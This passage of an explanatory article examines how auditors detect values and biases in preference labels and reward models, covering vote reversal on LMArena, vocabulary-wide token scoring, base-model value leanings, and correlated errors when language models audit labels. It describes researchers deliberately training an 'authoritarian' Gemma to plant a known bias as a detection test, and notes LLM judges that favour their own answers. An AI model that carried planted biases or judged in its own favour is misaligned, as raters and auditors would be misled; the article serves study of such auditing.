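The method can only find preferences about things that differ between the answers. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instructions, but PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, while Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values. In PRISM, the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, they differed more in content. If both answers in every pair about dogs reject smacking, an auditor can't learn from the labels what raters think of smacking, and shouldn't conclude that they have no view.

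Movva and colleagues also repeated their analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model and found very similar features. This is good evidence that the features don't depend on one company's embeddings, but it doesn't test the features' descriptions in the same way. One description is "refuses to provide advice that enables harmful, illegal, or unethical behavior". To write this, GPT-5 had to judge what was harmful or unethical, and GPT-5 mini had to make similar judgements to check it. Two models from the same company may well agree on these judgements, and then the description would pass the check even if a rater would disagree with them.

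### When a preference counts as unsafe

The researchers call three of LMArena's five strongest preferences potentially unsafe. They read pairs in which the refusal feature was strong and report that one answer "correctly" refused a toxic request, while the other often contained unsafe content. They conclude that many of the votes are misaligned. The data only show which answer won, so the researchers had to decide for themselves whether the refusal was correct.

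Most people would agree with them about a request for help with a violent crime. People are less likely to agree about another preference on their list, which favors answers that include sexual roleplay or descriptions over answers that avoid such content. Someone who thinks adults may read what they like would see nothing wrong with many of those votes. Some voters may also have been testing what the models would do, and their votes would then be weak evidence of their values.

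The researchers then reversed up to 1,000 of the LMArena votes in which the refusal feature was strongest, and trained reward models with and without the change. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark with fixed answers, accuracy rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent; random guessing would score 25 per cent. Performance on the other questions stayed about the same. Since only the reversed votes differed, this is strong evidence that those votes had caused much of the low score. But calling the new model safer assumes that the benchmark's answers are right about what is safe.

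The same judgement can affect public rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the votes reversed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. The reversed votes no longer record what the voters chose. Reversing votes may be justified for training, but a leaderboard that claims to show what users prefer would have to disclose it.

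Two other tools bring in a judgement at the same stage, when a person decides whether the pattern the tool found is desirable. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses GPT-4o to name the features inside a reward model and calls a feature positive if it correlates with what people prefer. The paper adds that positive features often reflect "desirable behaviors such as ethical reasoning". Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, condense preference data into a short list of written principles, which they say may help to identify "undesirable annotator biases".

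### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian and colleagues used ten reward models to score every token as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. An auditor who picks the test words finds only the biases she thought to look for. Scoring every token avoids this problem, although someone still has to choose the question and decide which results are worrying.

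Asking for the worst thing ever instead of the greatest helps to interpret the low scores for some groups of people. If a model gave "Jews" a low score as the greatest thing ever because it associated Jews with something bad, one might expect a high score as the worst. But in searches for short token sequences with one model, the word was among the lowest-scoring answers to both questions. This looks more like a tendency to score the word low regardless of the question. A chat model trained on these scores might then avoid mentioning Jews even when they are relevant, which the researchers call linguistic erasure.

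The paper also compares the models' rankings with people's, using votes from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia and asks, "Which do you rank higher?" The data cover more than 7,000 items and about 1.8 million votes from 12,515 users. The paper calls these votes "ground-truth" human preferences.

Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, averaged 0.29 between the models and the volunteers, and 0.55 between one model and another. Ignoring ties, this means that a model and the volunteers put about 65 per cent of pairs of items in the same order, and two models about 78 per cent. The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" ranked around 200th for the volunteers and around 6,600th for the models.

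These votes are a weak standard even for human preferences. The researchers acknowledge that the volunteers may not be representative and had no incentive to answer truthfully. Some items appeared in only six comparisons. The question also leaves "higher" undefined, so someone who ranks the universe above unconditional love may be thinking of importance or size.

The votes are weaker still as a standard for values. If the volunteers had also ranked "Black people" 6,600th, the models would have matched the "ground truth" on this item, but their low scores would be just as troubling. The scores are troubling because of a belief the auditor held before looking at any votes, that a person's race doesn't make them worth less. The comparison is still evidence that the models' low scores don't simply reflect general opinion, at least among the website's users.

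### Changing one cause at a time

The ten reward models also differed in a way that an auditor can study without deciding which values are right. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares models built on Llama with models built on Gemma. It uses psychologists' lists of words associated with agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). Across 54 versions of the question about the greatest or worst thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did when the question was positive, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher.

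The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages of the two groups were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random score from the higher group will exceed one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time. The preference is relative, since even the Llama-based models averaged more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33) among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

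These figures come from public models that differed in other ways too. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. The researchers therefore trained new reward models on a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same preference data and training settings. The difference appeared again, and the labels couldn't have caused it because they were identical.

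This design works without a moral standard because the correct answer cancels out. Let $T$ be the score that an answer ought to get, if there is one, and $s_L$ and $s_G$ the scores from the two models on a common scale. Their errors differ by

$$(s_L - T) - (s_G - T) = s_L - s_G$$

The auditor can measure the right-hand side without knowing $T$. Suppose one model ranks "freedom" 10th and the other ranks it 400th. If there is a correct rank, at least one model is wrong by 195 places or more, but the comparison can't show which one. Someone who thinks freedom and love have no correct order will say neither model is wrong.

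More preference data reduced the gap. During training on about 77,000 preferences from one dataset, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third and then stopped narrowing. The researchers also trained models on 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from a second dataset, and it seemed to take about 100,000 to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Qwen, leaned even more towards communion and still differed from the other two after training on 100,000 preferences. Two public reward models still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 preferences, but their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

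"Base model" also combines several possible causes. The Llama and Gemma models differed in size, design and training text, and the researchers started from versions already trained to follow instructions. They found the same pattern in the probabilities that earlier versions, without this training, assign to the words. This makes the original training a likely source, but doesn't show which texts were responsible.

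A reward model is an unreliable guide to what its raters value because its rankings also depend on the base model it was trained from. An auditor who found "freedom" at the top of a Llama-based model's ranking might conclude that the raters were individualists, even though the same labels would have put "love" at the top of a Gemma-based model's ranking. The auditor could train reward models on several base models and attribute to the raters only the preferences that appear in all of them. But base models learn from much of the same text, so some of their shared leanings would still look like the raters' values.

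An auditor can study raters in the same way, as with the dialect answers rewritten in standard English. If the labels change, the comparison shows what caused the change, but not whether it should affect the labels. For example, if the auditor changes "dog" to "puppy" and more raters reject the smack, some will say the labels should change because a puppy's age matters.

### Planting a known bias

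The 2026 study also needed to check one of its own tools. To compare two chat models directly, the researchers wanted a score showing which words one model favours more than the other. The simplest candidate is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, but this gives too much weight to words that neither model would ever use. They settled on

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\ln q - \ln p)$$

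where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the two models give a word. Suppose "duty" has a probability of 0.01 in one model and 0.2 in the other, while a fragment of computer code goes from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-8}$. The simple difference is 3.0 for "duty" and 9.2 for the code, so the code looks more important. The weighted score is about 0.31 for "duty" and almost zero for the code.

To test such scores, the researchers made an "authoritarian" version of Gemma by training it to answer questions about the best thing in the world with one of ten words, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "tradition". On nine questions it hadn't seen in training, it always answered with one of the ten. They tried eight ways of scoring the difference between this model and the original. When they formatted the questions as in training, four of the eight, including the weighted score, ranked all ten planted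 words at the top. The weighted score was also about zero for words from other moral categories, so it was detecting the planted change rather than a general disturbance.

The test doesn't depend on whether obedience is good or bad. The researchers knew which words they had planted, so they had an independent standard for judging whether the tool had found them, though not for judging anyone's values.

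The researchers also tested the tool in only one use, planting the bias in a chat model and looking for it in word probabilities. They did not plant it in preference labels or in a reward model, so the test doesn't show that vocabulary-wide scoring finds biases that raters introduce. The planted bias was also so extreme that the model had stopped giving any other answer. A tool that detects such a large change could easily miss a small one.

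A developer could use the same method on labels. Suppose the developer reverses 60 labels in which the answer in dialect won, then gives the dataset to an auditor who doesn't know which labels have changed. If the auditor's tool flags 45 of the 60, it finds 75 per cent of the planted cases. If it also flags 30 labels that the developer hadn't touched, and inspection shows that all 30 reflect the same bias, the dataset probably contained about $30/0.75 = 40$ such cases originally. This estimate assumes that natural cases are as easy to find as planted ones, but real prejudice may be harder to spot because raters often have a plausible reason for their choice. The developer should also run the tool on labels with no planted bias, or on shuffled ones, to see how often it reports patterns that aren't there.

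Planting can only test for biases that someone has thought of, so nobody is likely to plant a mistake that the developer, the auditor and the raters all share.

### Language models as auditors of labels

Language models now do much of the reading in these audits, and they also supply some of the labels. An auditing model may have learned from the same text as the model it checks, and may then make the same mistakes. Suppose a language model has labelled 1,000 pairs and got 200 wrong, and that the auditing model would also get 200 wrong. The number that both get wrong depends on the correlation $\phi$ between their errors:

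$$1000\,(0.2^2 + \phi \times 0.2 \times 0.8)$$

The auditing model rejects a label whenever it would have chosen the other answer:

| Correlation between errors | Wrong labels missed | Wrong labels caught | Correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.39 | 102 | 98 | 98 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row uses the average correlation that Kohli measured between nine language models' errors. At that correlation, the auditor misses about half of the wrong labels, compared with a fifth if the errors were independent. It also rejects fewer labels in total (196 instead of 320), so the dataset looks better even though it contains just as many mistakes.

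For values, researchers can measure only how far models depart from people's judgements. All nine models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested seemed to set a much higher bar than people do for saying that a comment dehumanized someone. An auditor who used one of these models to check another's labels would probably accept many labels that people would reject.

Zhang, Hung and colleagues (*AURA*, 2026) try to reduce this dependence with a small amount of human checking. They cite evidence that language models acting as judges are influenced by the order, length and formatting of answers, and tend to favour their own. They warn that if an audit starts from examples the suspect judge rates as reliable, it may preserve and amplify the judge's bias. Their method starts instead from a few of the judge's decisions that people have confirmed. It estimates how likely people are to agree with each remaining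 decision, then asks them to check those whose estimates are most uncertain or would affect many others, and uses their answers to update the estimates.

This saves human effort, but it could miss mistakes in decisions rated with high confidence. AURA represents answers with features from an existing reward model. If that model and the judge both favour well-formatted answers, the method may give high confidence to decisions that people would reverse, and be unlikely to send them for human review. An auditor could also send people a random sample of the confident decisions. If people would reverse 5 per cent of these, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that they would reverse. The auditor could also repeat the analysis with a reward model built on a different base model and examine the decisions whose estimates change.

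AURA's target is agreement with people, so even a perfect version would inherit their mistakes, including any prejudice against dialect.
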